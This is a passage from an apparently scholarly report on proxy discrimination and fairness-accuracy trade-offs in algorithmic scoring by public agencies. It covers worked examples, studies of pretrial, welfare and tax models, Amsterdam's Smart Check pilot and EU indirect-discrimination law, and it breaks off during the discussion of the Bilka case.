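If the agency deletes X as well as S, everyone gets the average risk of 0.175. The gap between the groups disappears, but the agency can do no better than choosing claims at random. Deleting X removes the proxy effect, but also the 0.05 of the 0.11 weight on moving house that had nothing to do with S.

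Early versions of the US Parole Commission's Salient Factor Score, which predicts reoffending, used employment, education and family characteristics. The commission dropped these because it considered them "heavily correlated with race", but it kept previous convictions. Yang and Dobbie argue against partial deletion of this kind because the tool loses any information employment provides about reoffending among people of the same race, while criminal history continues to act as a proxy for race.

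Agencies sometimes defend leaving out the protected attribute by saying it would hardly improve accuracy. Allegheny County gave this as one reason for omitting race from its screening tool. Race may add little accuracy because it carries no information about child removals beyond what the other features provide, in which case there is little or no proxy effect. Or it may add little because the other features reveal race so well that the model has already absorbed its effect. The county could tell which explanation is right by fitting the model with and without race and comparing the weights on the other features.

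### Correcting the weight

Pope and Sydnor's method keeps the feature but removes the proxy effect. It has two steps:

1. Fit the model with S, so that each feature gets the weight it has among people with the same S.
2. Score everyone as if their S were the population average.

In the example the average is 0.5, so the score is 0.10 + 0.05X + 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.15 + 0.05X. The weight on moving house returns to 0.05, and a person's own S does not affect their score. Using the average keeps the scores correct on average across the population. If the agency dropped the last term instead, the ranking would be the same but the average score would be 0.125 rather than 0.175, so a fixed threshold might flag fewer people.

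The agency can't make this correction without data on S. Data on X and Y alone show only that errors are 11 percentage points more common among people who moved. Moving might account for all 11 points, 5 of them or none, depending on how strongly S affects errors and how strongly it correlates with moving.

After the correction, the average score is 0.19 for people with S = 1 and 0.16 for everyone else. The 0.03 gap remains because people with S = 1 move more often and moving has some predictive value of its own. This explanation doesn't settle whether the agency should accept the gap. If people with S = 1 move more often because landlords treat them unfairly, Hellman's objection to compounding injustice applies to the whole weight on moving, and the method removes only part of that weight.

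The correction also changes who gets an inaccurate score. The model that used only X made its largest errors on the 200 people who did not fit the usual pattern. The corrected model scores everyone with S = 1 0.05 below their actual risk and everyone else 0.05 above it. This favours people with S = 1 if a high score leads to an inspection, but disadvantages them if it leads to help.

Pope and Sydnor applied their method to the US programme for profiling unemployed workers. Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven (2021) report in *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* that the method reduced the share of Black jobseekers in the high-risk group from 22% to 16%, with some loss of predictive power. Pope and Sydnor report that the method preserves accuracy better than banning contentious features such as zip codes.

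Whether the change benefits Black jobseekers depends on what the state does with the scores. Kentucky scores claimants from 1 to 20 and sends them to mandatory training, highest scores first, until the money runs out. Van Landeghem and colleagues question whether a state should summon minorities to demanding courses more often because employers discriminate against them. They see less of a problem if a high score brings an extra opportunity. On that view, the fall from 22% to 16% could spare people a burden in one programme and deprive them of useful help in another.

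### Three algorithms for pretrial release

Yang and Dobbie call a score race neutral if it neither uses race directly nor contains proxy effects. They compare three algorithms that meet this standard:

- **Excluding inputs** drops race and every feature that correlates with it.
- **Colorblinding inputs** is Pope and Sydnor's method applied to race.
- **Minorities as whites** fits the model on white people only and applies the resulting weights to everyone.

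Colorblinding inputs and minorities as whites give a feature the same weight if it predicts the outcome equally well in both groups. In Yang and Dobbie's hypothetical example of 100 defendants, a criminal record predicts missed court dates differently for Black and white defendants. It adds 66.6 percentage points to the predicted risk under minorities as whites, which fits the model only to white defendants, and 54.1 points under colorblinding inputs, which fits it to everyone and controls for race. As a result, the gap between the average predictions for Black and white defendants is 0.33 under minorities as whites and 0.27 under colorblinding inputs. The gap is 0.35 when the model only omits race.

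Using white people as the reference group is a judgement, and an agency could choose another group. Yang and Dobbie use white people because official records may be more accurate for them. If the police arrest Black people more readily, an arrest is weaker evidence of how a Black person behaved, and a model fitted on white people avoids learning from those arrests. But the agency then applies the model to everyone's record, so a Black defendant with unjustified arrests still gets a higher score.

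They tested the algorithms on New York City court records from November 2008 to November 2013. The sample was 264,379 cases against Black and white men whom the courts had released before trial, and 76% of them involved Black defendants. Judges in New York could set bail only to make defendants return to court, so the models predicted missed court dates. Black defendants missed a court date in 16% of cases and white defendants in 10%.

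The models had eleven inputs, including age, the current charge, previous convictions and previous missed court dates. Yang and Dobbie chose them to resemble those of the Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial tool that excludes race, education and neighbourhood for fairness reasons. All eleven correlated with race, so the excluding-inputs algorithm could use none of them.

In a sample this large, even a weak correlation is statistically significant, and most of the proxy effects were small. The largest was for charges of driving under the influence, which 12% of white defendants and 4% of Black defendants faced. Such a charge lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 percentage points in the model with race and by 7.2 points in the model without it. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 points in the model with race and by 2.8 points in the model without it.

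Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest scores. The table shows the results for two release rates.

| Model | Black share of those released (50% released) | Missed court (50% released) | Black share of those released (90% released) | Missed court (90% released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race as an input | 63.6% | 8.35% | 73.8% | 12.58% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 8.38% | 74.3% | 12.61% |
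| Colorblinding inputs | 70.4% | 8.40% | 74.3% | 12.60% |
| Minorities as whites | 70.3% | 8.42% | 74.5% | 12.90% |

At a release rate of 50%, leaving out race raised the Black share of those released by almost 6 percentage points, and removing the proxy effects added only about 0.9 more. At 70%, the "minorities as whites" model released slightly fewer Black defendants than the model that only left out race. With these eleven inputs, most of the increase came from leaving out race. A tool with richer data, such as employment and neighbourhood, might have much larger proxy effects.

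Accuracy also fell very little. Yang and Dobbie estimate that, at a release rate of 50%, colorblinding inputs would have released 3,500 more Black defendants over the period than the model without race, with 76 more missed court dates. These figures appear to apply the differences in percentages to all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing. Since the courts would release only half of those defendants, about 1,700 more releases and 38 more missed court dates may be closer. The number of releases is fixed, so each additional Black defendant released would replace a white one.

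The loss in accuracy was small partly because none of the models predicted missed court dates well. Even the model that used race explained only 4.5% of the variation. The data also lack outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail, so the weights may not hold for the people whom a new tool would release.

### Changing the feature's values

Sharma's feature adjuster changes the values of a feature instead of its weight. It is for features with some values that reveal S. A simple change of this kind is trimming. A very long credit history reveals that a borrower is old, so a lender could treat all histories above a certain length as equal. The adjuster learns a more complicated change, which can differ from person to person:

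adjusted value = original value + g(the person's other features)

The function g may be a neural network or a set of decision trees. Training looks for corrections that minimise

M² + λ × (average squared correction)

M is approximately the highest share of group members in any region of the adjusted feature. It is large if some values reveal S and small if the group is spread evenly. The penalty λ discourages large corrections, which would destroy useful information. Training the adjuster requires S, but applying it requires only a person's features.

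Sharma first tested the adjuster on simulated data. It reduced the highest group share by 35% to 72%, and every feature that had failed the proxy test then passed it. When the original feature strongly predicted the outcome, adjusting it preserved 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost.

The second test used the Californian data in which education had revealed membership of the category "some other race" at B = 3. The model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The table shows the results with a neural network as the adjuster and accuracy measured by AUC.

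| Version of the education feature | Highest group share in any region | Gain in AUC over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| With random noise | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

With λ = 0.05, the adjuster removed most of the concentration and kept about three-quarters of the feature's value. Random noise of the strength shown removed nearly all the value but left most of the concentration. The choice of method had little effect on accuracy, though, because even deleting education would have reduced the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887.

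The adjuster solves a different problem from Pope and Sydnor's method. For example, the moving-house feature passed Sharma's test at B = 19, so at that setting the adjuster would leave its inflated weight unchanged. Sharma also acknowledges that several adjusted features can together still reveal S.

The adjuster is also hard to explain to the people it scores. Two people with the same schooling can get different education values because their other features differ. The adjuster uses the information about S in those other features, so it in effect treats people according to an estimate of their group. A benefits office using it would have to tell a claimant that the model had changed accurate information about them, and that the change depended partly on which group their other data suggested.

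### When features work differently in each group

Pope and Sydnor's method gives each feature the same weight for everyone. If, in the example, moving house raised the risk of an error by 10 points for people with S = 1 and had no effect for everyone else, the corrected weight would still be 5 points, which would be wrong for both groups.

In the New York data, for example, a property charge lowered the predicted risk of missing court by 1.3 points in the model fitted on everyone, but raised it by 2.6 points among white defendants. The colorblinding-inputs algorithm blends the relationships for Black and white defendants, and the result mostly reflects Black defendants because they are three-quarters of the sample. The minorities-as-whites algorithm does not use the relationship between features and risk among Black defendants, which may be why it had the highest rate of missed court dates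 when 90% of defendants were released.

An agency could avoid this loss of accuracy by letting every weight differ by group. But then two people with identical records would get different scores because of S, which the correction was supposed to prevent.

### When the model is not linear

A linear model has a separate term for the effect of S, so the agency can replace that term with an average. Machine learning models often have no such term. The legal scholar Talia Gillis illustrated the problem with the lasso, a form of regression that drops features that add little to its predictions. The lasso kept race when trained on some random samples of the data and dropped it when trained on others, so the correction depended on the sample.

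Yang and Dobbie reply that developers can clean each feature before training by subtracting the part that race predicts and giving the model only what is left. This works for a linear regression, but it can fail badly for the flexible models it is meant for. In the benefit example, 80% of people with S = 1 moved, so their cleaned values are 0.2 if they moved and −0.8 if they did not. For everyone else, the values are 0.8 and −0.2. The cleaned feature has no correlation with S, but each of its four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree could use it to recover S. The agency would also need to know each new claimant's S to clean their data.

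The agency could also fit a flexible model with S, score each person once as a member of each group, and average the two scores, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. In a linear model this gives the same result as Pope and Sydnor's method. The average becomes unreliable where the groups hardly overlap. In Rotterdam's data, for example, few people who went to school in the Netherlands spent any time under the language requirement. For someone who did spend time under it, the score that treats them as having gone to school in the Netherlands would be little more than a guess.

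The "minorities as whites" method is easier to combine with machine learning because it trains the model only on data from white people. The model can still predict poorly for people whose features are rare in that group. Developers can also change the training data, for instance by giving some cases more weight, as Amsterdam did with a welfare model.

### Biased labels and missing data on S

Correcting for proxy effects can fix some label errors but not others. In the earlier biased-label example, inspectors wrongly recorded errors in an additional 10% of claims from people with S = 1. Pope and Sydnor's method would give moving house its true weight of 0.05, because the inspectors' bias ends up entirely in the weight on S, which no longer affects the ranking.

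Now suppose the inspectors are harsh only towards people who have S = 1 and have moved. A model trained without S would give moving house a weight of 0.13. Pope and Sydnor's method reduces it to 0.10, still twice the true weight, because part of the inspectors' bias looks like an effect of moving. The "minorities as whites" method would recover the true weight, since the inspectors treated the people with S = 0 correctly.

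Changing the reference group doesn't help if the label is wrong for everyone. If inspectors look harder at all claims from people who have moved, moving will predict recorded errors in both groups, and any method that keeps the feature will still give it too much weight. Yang and Dobbie accept this limitation and recommend choosing an outcome that officials are less likely to record unequally. They know of no systematic way to correct biased features such as criminal records.

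All these corrections also require S for the people in the training data, but not for the people the finished model scores. If the agency instead estimated S from names and addresses and was wrong about a random 10% of claimants in each group, controlling for the estimate would reduce the weight on moving house only from 0.11 to 0.078, leaving almost half of the proxy effect. A statistics office could avoid this problem by linking recorded data on S to the training file, fitting the model itself and giving the agency only the weights.

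### Using S when scoring people

The corrections assume that a person's protected attribute should not affect their score. This assumption can hurt a disadvantaged group if the other features do not show its members' needs.

Suppose a health service has 2,000 patients and can offer a preventive check to 800 of them. A fifth of each group will become seriously ill. The only useful feature is a warning sign that doctors note in the patient's file, but patients with S = 1 have worse access to doctors, so the sign is often missing from their files.

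| | S = 1 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will become ill | 200 | 200 |
| With a recorded warning sign | 120, of whom 80 become ill | 240, of whom 160 become ill |
| Without one | 880, of whom 120 become ill | 760, of whom 40 become ill |

Patients with a recorded sign have a 67% risk in both groups, so any sensible model will select all 360 of them. That leaves 440 places. A model without S gives the remaining patients the same score, and filling the places at random would reach about 43 people who become ill. A model with S can assign patients without a recorded sign a risk of 14% if S = 1 and 5% otherwise. Giving all the remaining places to patients with S = 1 would reach 60 people who become ill. Using S therefore finds more illness and gives more care to the group with worse access. Pope and Sydnor's method would do no better than the model without S, because it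 would also give all patients without a recorded sign the same score.

In 2018, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued more generally, using college admissions as their example, that including race and gender "can increase both equity and efficiency" (quoted by Yang and Dobbie). They propose that decision-makers rank people using the most accurate predictions available, including those that use race, and then set a different threshold for each group to get the mix they want. Yang and Dobbie agree that this achieves a given racial mix more accurately than their own algorithms, but doubt that it is legal in the United States. The gain would probably be slight in their New York data, because even the model that used race had a rate of missed court dates only 0.05 points below the rate with colorblinding inputs.

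Eidelson adds the moral argument that attention to race can be part of treating someone as an individual. In a society with racial bias, the same record can mean different things for people of different races, so an official who ignores race may misjudge what someone has achieved. For example, a student with good grades from a school that expected little of pupils of her race may be more capable than the grades suggest.

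The use of sex in bail decisions is a simpler case. Yang and Dobbie note that women are less likely than men to miss court or be rearrested before their case ends. A tool that leaves out sex can therefore overstate women's risk, and some women may stay in jail because their predicted risk is based partly on the behaviour of men with similar records.

The argument does not apply to every model. In the benefit example, adding S would widen the gap between the groups from 0.066 to 0.13, and more people with S = 1 would face checks. Using S helps a group when the other features overstate its members' risk or, in a programme that offers help, understate their need. An agency can test for this by comparing the outcomes of people from different groups who have the same score.

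The hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The manufacturer and the researchers reduced this difference by 84% by changing the label, without using race. In the 2024 study of tax audits, a simulated model selected Black claimants more often than their true errors justified. This is consistent with features that overstate their risk, in which case adding race to the model could narrow the gap. The tax authority would then have to record every claimant's race and defend giving different scores to two people with identical returns.

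A government may often do better to collect the information that S stands in for. In the health example, S is useful only because it helps identify people who have trouble seeing a doctor. Asking patients when they last had an appointment might identify them more precisely, and would also find patients with S = 0 who have the same trouble. Until the health service has such data, leaving out S will make it miss more of the people whose illness nobody has recorded.

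## How much accuracy fairness costs in public programmes

A fairness constraint can't improve the best accuracy a model could achieve on a given label. Suppose an agency considers every model it could build and picks the one with the fewest errors. If it then considers only models that flag men and women at the same rate, the best of these can't have fewer errors than the first pick, because it was already a candidate in the first search. The constraint lowers the best achievable accuracy unless one of the most accurate models already meets it.

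This argument leaves open the size of the cost, which can be close to zero for two reasons. First, agencies rarely use the best possible model, so better data or a better method may improve both fairness and accuracy. Second, a fairness constraint mostly changes decisions about people near the threshold, whose risks are similar. Suppose a programme with 500 places gives 40 of them to different people to treat two groups more equally. If the people who lose a place have a 52% chance of needing it and those who gain one have a 48% chance, the programme reaches, on average, 1.6 fewer people who need it. In the New York court data, removing the proxy effects of race hardly changed the rate of missed court dates.

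### Four programmes with limited places

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much accuracy models lost when they were made fairer in four settings. Three were projects with public bodies: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas; housing inspections in San Jose, California; and support for pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a charity through which teachers raise money for classroom supplies.

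| Setting | Outcome predicted | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Return to jail within a year | 500 | 12% | White and non-white people |
| Housing | Safety violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Schools | Pupil does not return next year | 10,000 | 25% | Pupils much older than their classmates and others |
| Crowdfunding | Project not fully funded in four months | 1,000 | 24% | Poorer and richer schools |

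All four programmes offer help or protection, so the researchers were mainly concerned that a programme would miss people in need. They measured fairness by recall, the share of people with the outcome whom the model selects, and accuracy by precision, the share of selected people who have the outcome.

Their adjustment gives each group its own threshold:

1. Rank the members of each group by score, using a past cohort whose outcomes are known.
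2. Move down the rankings until recall is the same in every group and the selected people fill all the places.
3. Record how many places each group received, and give each group that number in the next cohort.

For example, suppose 200 white people and 200 Black people will return to jail, and the 500 people with the highest scores include 120 of those white people and 80 of those Black people. Recall is 60% for white people and 40% for Black people. The adjustment moves places from white people to Black people until recall is equal, perhaps at about 50%.

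Before the adjustment, all four settings had large disparities. In Johnson County, recall was about 50% higher for white people, and the disparity among the pupils in El Salvador reached 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities when Rodolfa and colleagues tested it on later data. Precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any setting, and none of the changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84).

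The tests compared only five to ten time periods per setting, so a high p-value does not rule out a small loss of accuracy. In El Salvador, a loss of 1 percentage point would mean that 100 of the 10,000 places went to pupils who would have stayed in school anyway. In a later talk, *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?*, Ghani presented the choice to policymakers as a menu of options, in which two fairer designs each cost 2% more than the most efficient one.

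The researchers suggest that accuracy fell only slightly partly because places were scarce. When a programme can select only a few people, many of those just above and just below the threshold have the outcome, so swapping some of them has little effect on accuracy. A programme with more places would have to make larger adjustments. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found a similar pattern in a model that scores the prospects of reuniting children in care with their families. A fairness correction reduced accuracy at the low and average risk thresholds but had almost no effect at the high one.

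Fairness would probably also reduce accuracy more if the features predicted the outcome much less well for one group. The finding also covers only one measure of fairness, equal recall, which depends on the label. In Johnson County, equal recall means that the model is equally likely to find people from each group who will be jailed. If police there jail Black people more readily for the same conduct, the model may not be equally likely to find people from each group who need care.

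### What later studies found

A follow-up by Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, compared separate thresholds with other remedies on the same four problems. Only methods that used separate thresholds consistently removed the disparities without appreciably reducing precision. Deleting the protected attribute narrowed the gap somewhat in the school and crowdfunding data, had no effect in housing, and made the mental health model slightly less fair. It also reduced precision in the school data.

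The follow-up also tested the simpler approach of training many models and picking a fair one. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) quotes Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that there are "almost always" several equally accurate models, some of which discriminate less. But in the follow-up's four policy settings, picking a fairer model usually reduced precision considerably. Fairer models of equal accuracy may exist but not be among those an agency trains.

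The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of model. On one benchmark in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the difference between groups' rates of positive predictions fell by 96% to 97% for all three models. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for gradient boosting and 14.8 for logistic regression, but only 1.0 for a random forest. Requiring several kinds of fairness at once tends to reduce accuracy further. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), even an idealised classifier lost accuracy when it had to meet four constraints together.

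The largest body of evidence that fairness and accuracy can improve together comes from property tax. American assessors estimate the value of each home to set its tax. When they know little about a house, their estimates tend towards the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much and owners of expensive homes too little. Better information can correct both errors. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 26 million sales. When simple models were given more facts about each property, fairness and accuracy both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. When census data about neighbourhoods was added to the assessments that counties actually use, both changed significantly in 238 counties, and both improved in 229 of them.

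The census data did not include race but did include income, education and unemployment, which an auditor might well flag as proxies for race. Adding them lowered the average assessment in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. Features that correlate with race can therefore reduce a racial disparity if they correct an earlier error.

More accurate assessments do not always make a property tax fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can make assessments more accurate overall while shifting more of the tax onto cheaper homes.

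The property tax results also depend on defining fairness as taxing every home in proportion to its price. By that definition, a perfectly accurate assessment is perfectly fair. But a perfectly accurate fraud model would flag two groups at different rates if they committed fraud at different rates. An agency that insisted on flagging both groups at the same rate would then have to accept errors.

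### Why some measures of fairness conflict

Some measures of fairness also conflict with one another. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FDR its false discovery rate. Correct flags make up a share p × recall of the group, and wrongful flags a share (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrongful to correct flags is FDR / (1 − FDR), so

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × recall

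If two groups have different base rates, a model can't have the same recall, false positive rate and false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) for both groups, unless it makes no wrongful flags or no correct ones. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published versions of this impossibility result in 2017.

For example, a model might have a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 claimants, with base rates of 10% and 40%.

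| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims flagged | 60 of 100 | 240 of 400 |
| Correct claims flagged | 90 of 900 | 60 of 600 |
| False discovery rate | 90 of 150 = 60% | 60 of 300 = 20% |

The false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) is 60% in group A and 20% in group B. To lower A's rate to 20% at the same recall, the model could flag only 15 of A's 900 correct claims. A's false positive rate would then be 1.7%, compared with 10% for B.

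The result rules out full equality on all these measures, but an agency can sometimes narrow the gaps on several at once. Suppose the model had first flagged 360 of the correct claims in group A, and the agency reduced this to 270. The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 30 percentage points to 20, the gap in false discovery rates from 66 to 62, and the gap in the share of claimants flagged from 12 to 3.

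### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to choose between these measures when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing it in 2019 to take over the first check from caseworkers. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but find a higher share of incorrect applications. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

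The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but a council of benefit recipients and advocates opposed it. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, and in March 2022 called for an end to the experiment. It argued that an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. None was explicitly a protected attribute, and the designers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each feature contributed to a score. The city sent applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

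The labels came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The journalists could not see individual records, so they designed tests that the city ran for them. The table shows results for the first model.

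| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on efficiency. By the city's chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

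The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones had applications that deserved investigation. Because these base rates differ so much, the conflict between measures was substantial. If the model's recall and false discovery rate had been the same for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, the formula shows that its false positive rate would have been 43% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, which is almost exactly the gap the city found. But the base rates come from investigators' judgements, so they may partly reflect how strictly investigators treated each group.

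The city then reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to investigation-worthy cases with a non-Western nationality and more weight to those with a Western one. For cases that did not deserve investigation, it did the reverse. A standard formula for weights of this kind, described by Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, is

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

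Suppose the data contain 500 cases from each group, and 300 cases in one group and 200 in the other warrant investigation. The formula gives each of the 300 cases a weight of 0.83 and each of the 200 a weight of 1.25, so both sets count as 250 cases. The model then learns from data in which group and label are unrelated, so a feature's information about the group does little to help predict the label.

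In tests, reweighting removed almost all of the difference in the false positive share between Western and non-Western nationalities. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and it went ahead with a live pilot.

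### What went wrong in the pilot

The pilot lasted about three months in 2023, though sources differ on the dates. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public register, gives April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more applicants than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be correct. The disparities also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men, whereas the first model had disadvantaged men.

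The project manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It returned to screening by caseworkers, although the city had found in its own tests that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Pulitzer Center reports that one of the data scientists pointed out that this decision also favoured a biased process.

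The trade-off between fairness and accuracy explains only part of what happened with Smart Check. It probably accounts for the wider gap in false discovery rates after reweighting, since the city had equalised a different measure for groups with different base rates. The larger gap for parents was a side effect of a correction that considered only nationality. It was not mathematically inevitable, and the city could have included parenthood in its tests.

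Poor calibration explains much of the increase in flags. A model trained on data in which half the cases are positive will overstate risk in a population where few are. If the true rate among applicants was 7%, and the training data differed from the population only in the proportion of positive cases, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real risk of about 9%. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold, without giving up any fairness.

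The false positive share favoured one group in the tests and the other in the pilot. The impossibility result can't explain this reversal, because only one measure was involved. The most likely explanation is that the applicants in the pilot differed from the people in the training data. The weights cancelled a link between nationality and the label in past investigations. If that link was weaker among new applicants, the same weights would have overcorrected. Chance may also have contributed. If staff later cleared 14% of all applicants after a flag, and half of the applicants were women, a difference of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in nine.

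An agency can reduce both problems by training on a random sample of applications, which would have a realistic base rate and include people caseworkers never suspected. It would also have to keep measuring disparities after launch, because disparities that were absent in testing can appear later.

### How a constraint can hurt the group it is meant to protect

A fairness constraint can make predictions worse for the people it is supposed to help, particularly when being flagged brings a benefit. Ionescu and colleagues simulated this with a disease that affected 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority. The minority made up a fifth of the population, and the labels were correct. Reweighting made the models treat both groups as having the same risk, so they underestimated the minority's risk. The share of ill minority members whom the models missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about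 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members.

The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more people in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the pattern was similar for six types of model. A health agency that looked only at accuracy and the gap would conclude that it had made the model fairer with no downside.

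In Amsterdam, a similar shift would have spared some non-Western applicants an investigation. But missing an error does not always help the applicant, since anyone overpaid may have to return the money later.

Critics of fairness constraints also argue that if a constraint on bail or parole decisions leads courts to release more people who go on to commit crimes, the public is harmed. Where the victims live in the same neighbourhoods as the people released, much of that harm may fall on the group the constraint was meant to protect.

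### Accuracy against a biased label

All these arguments assume that the label is correct. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that if the label is biased, predicting it less accurately does not necessarily make the policy worse, because the policy's goal was not to reproduce the label. The same reasoning applies to the hospital programme that used medical spending to measure illness.

The earlier example of harsh inspectors shows how this can work. The inspectors recorded errors in an additional 10% of claims from people with S = 1, although only moving house affected the true risk. Suppose the agency can check 500 of the 1,000 claims. If it picks those with the highest recorded risk, it will check everyone with S = 1. If it may direct at most 80% of its checks at people with S = 1, its best choice is to check everyone who moved.

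| | No constraint | At most 80% with S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors according to the recorded label | 120 | 115 |
| True errors | 70 | 75 |

The constraint adds 5 errors when measured against the agency's own records, but with it the agency actually finds 5 more cases. This is consistent with the argument that a constraint can't raise the best achievable accuracy on a given label, because the improvement is on a different label from the one the agency used.

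Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested their argument on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS relies on arrest data, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. The researchers trained models on the data and required them to rate Black and other defendants low-risk at similar rates. In the most equal model, accuracy on the original outcome variable fell by 30.93% for Black defendants and 4.51% for other defendants.

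They then compared the predictions with follow-up data on reoffending. The number of people the model wrongly rated high-risk fell from 90 to 3, but the number it wrongly rated low-risk rose from 231 to 421. Total errors rose from 321 to 424. In the study, a low-risk rating is the "positive" outcome, so false positives are people rated low-risk who reoffended.

These results do not show that the constraint caused no loss of accuracy. The adjusted model wrongly rated almost no one in either group as high-risk, which suggests that it became much more lenient towards everyone. A court could achieve something similar by raising the original model's threshold for a high-risk rating. The follow-up data cannot establish the true loss either, because they also depend on arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested.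 Their argument gives a good reason to distrust the measured loss of accuracy, but there could still be a real one.

A second example, from an earlier study of mortgages, has the same limitation. A fairness constraint raised the number of Black applicants whom a model approved from 4,722 to 12,494 and reduced its overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points. But the label was whether lenders had approved the application, so accuracy measured agreement with past lenders' decisions. The researchers could not tell whether the additional borrowers would have benefited without knowing whether those borrowers could repay.

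The effect of reweighting also depends on whether, and in which direction, the records are biased. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of depression after childbirth. If a minority has a higher rate and doctors record its cases accurately, reweighting will hide real illness. If doctors screen its members less often, the group's rate will appear lower than it is, and reweighting may partly correct the records.

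A benefits agency can investigate this more easily than a court can. It could ask a second team to reassess a random sample of claims, with names and nationalities removed, and compare the results with the original labels. If the second team found fewer errors in non-Dutch applicants' claims than the first had, some of the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint would have been agreement with the first team's mistakes.

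## What the law says about proxies in public decisions

Whether an agency's present model is lawful can depend on how much accuracy the agency would lose by treating groups more equally. European courts ask whether a public body needs a rule that puts a group at a disadvantage, and a fairer model that works almost as well is good evidence that the rule is unnecessary. In the United States, federal departments used to ask a similar question about the programmes they fund, but several stopped between December 2025 and July 2026.

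### Indirect discrimination in Europe

Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, a neutral rule discriminates indirectly if it puts people of a certain racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage and the body applying the rule cannot justify it. The rule is justified if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. Britain's Equality Act uses much the same test.

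The test goes back to *Bilka*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1986. Bilka, a German department store, paid part-time workers an occupational pension only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 years out of 20. The store wanted to discourage part-time work, arguing that part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court held that if the rule excluded far more women than men, Bilka had to show that the rule met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary for meeting it. The Court left the German courts to decide whether Bilka had shown this.

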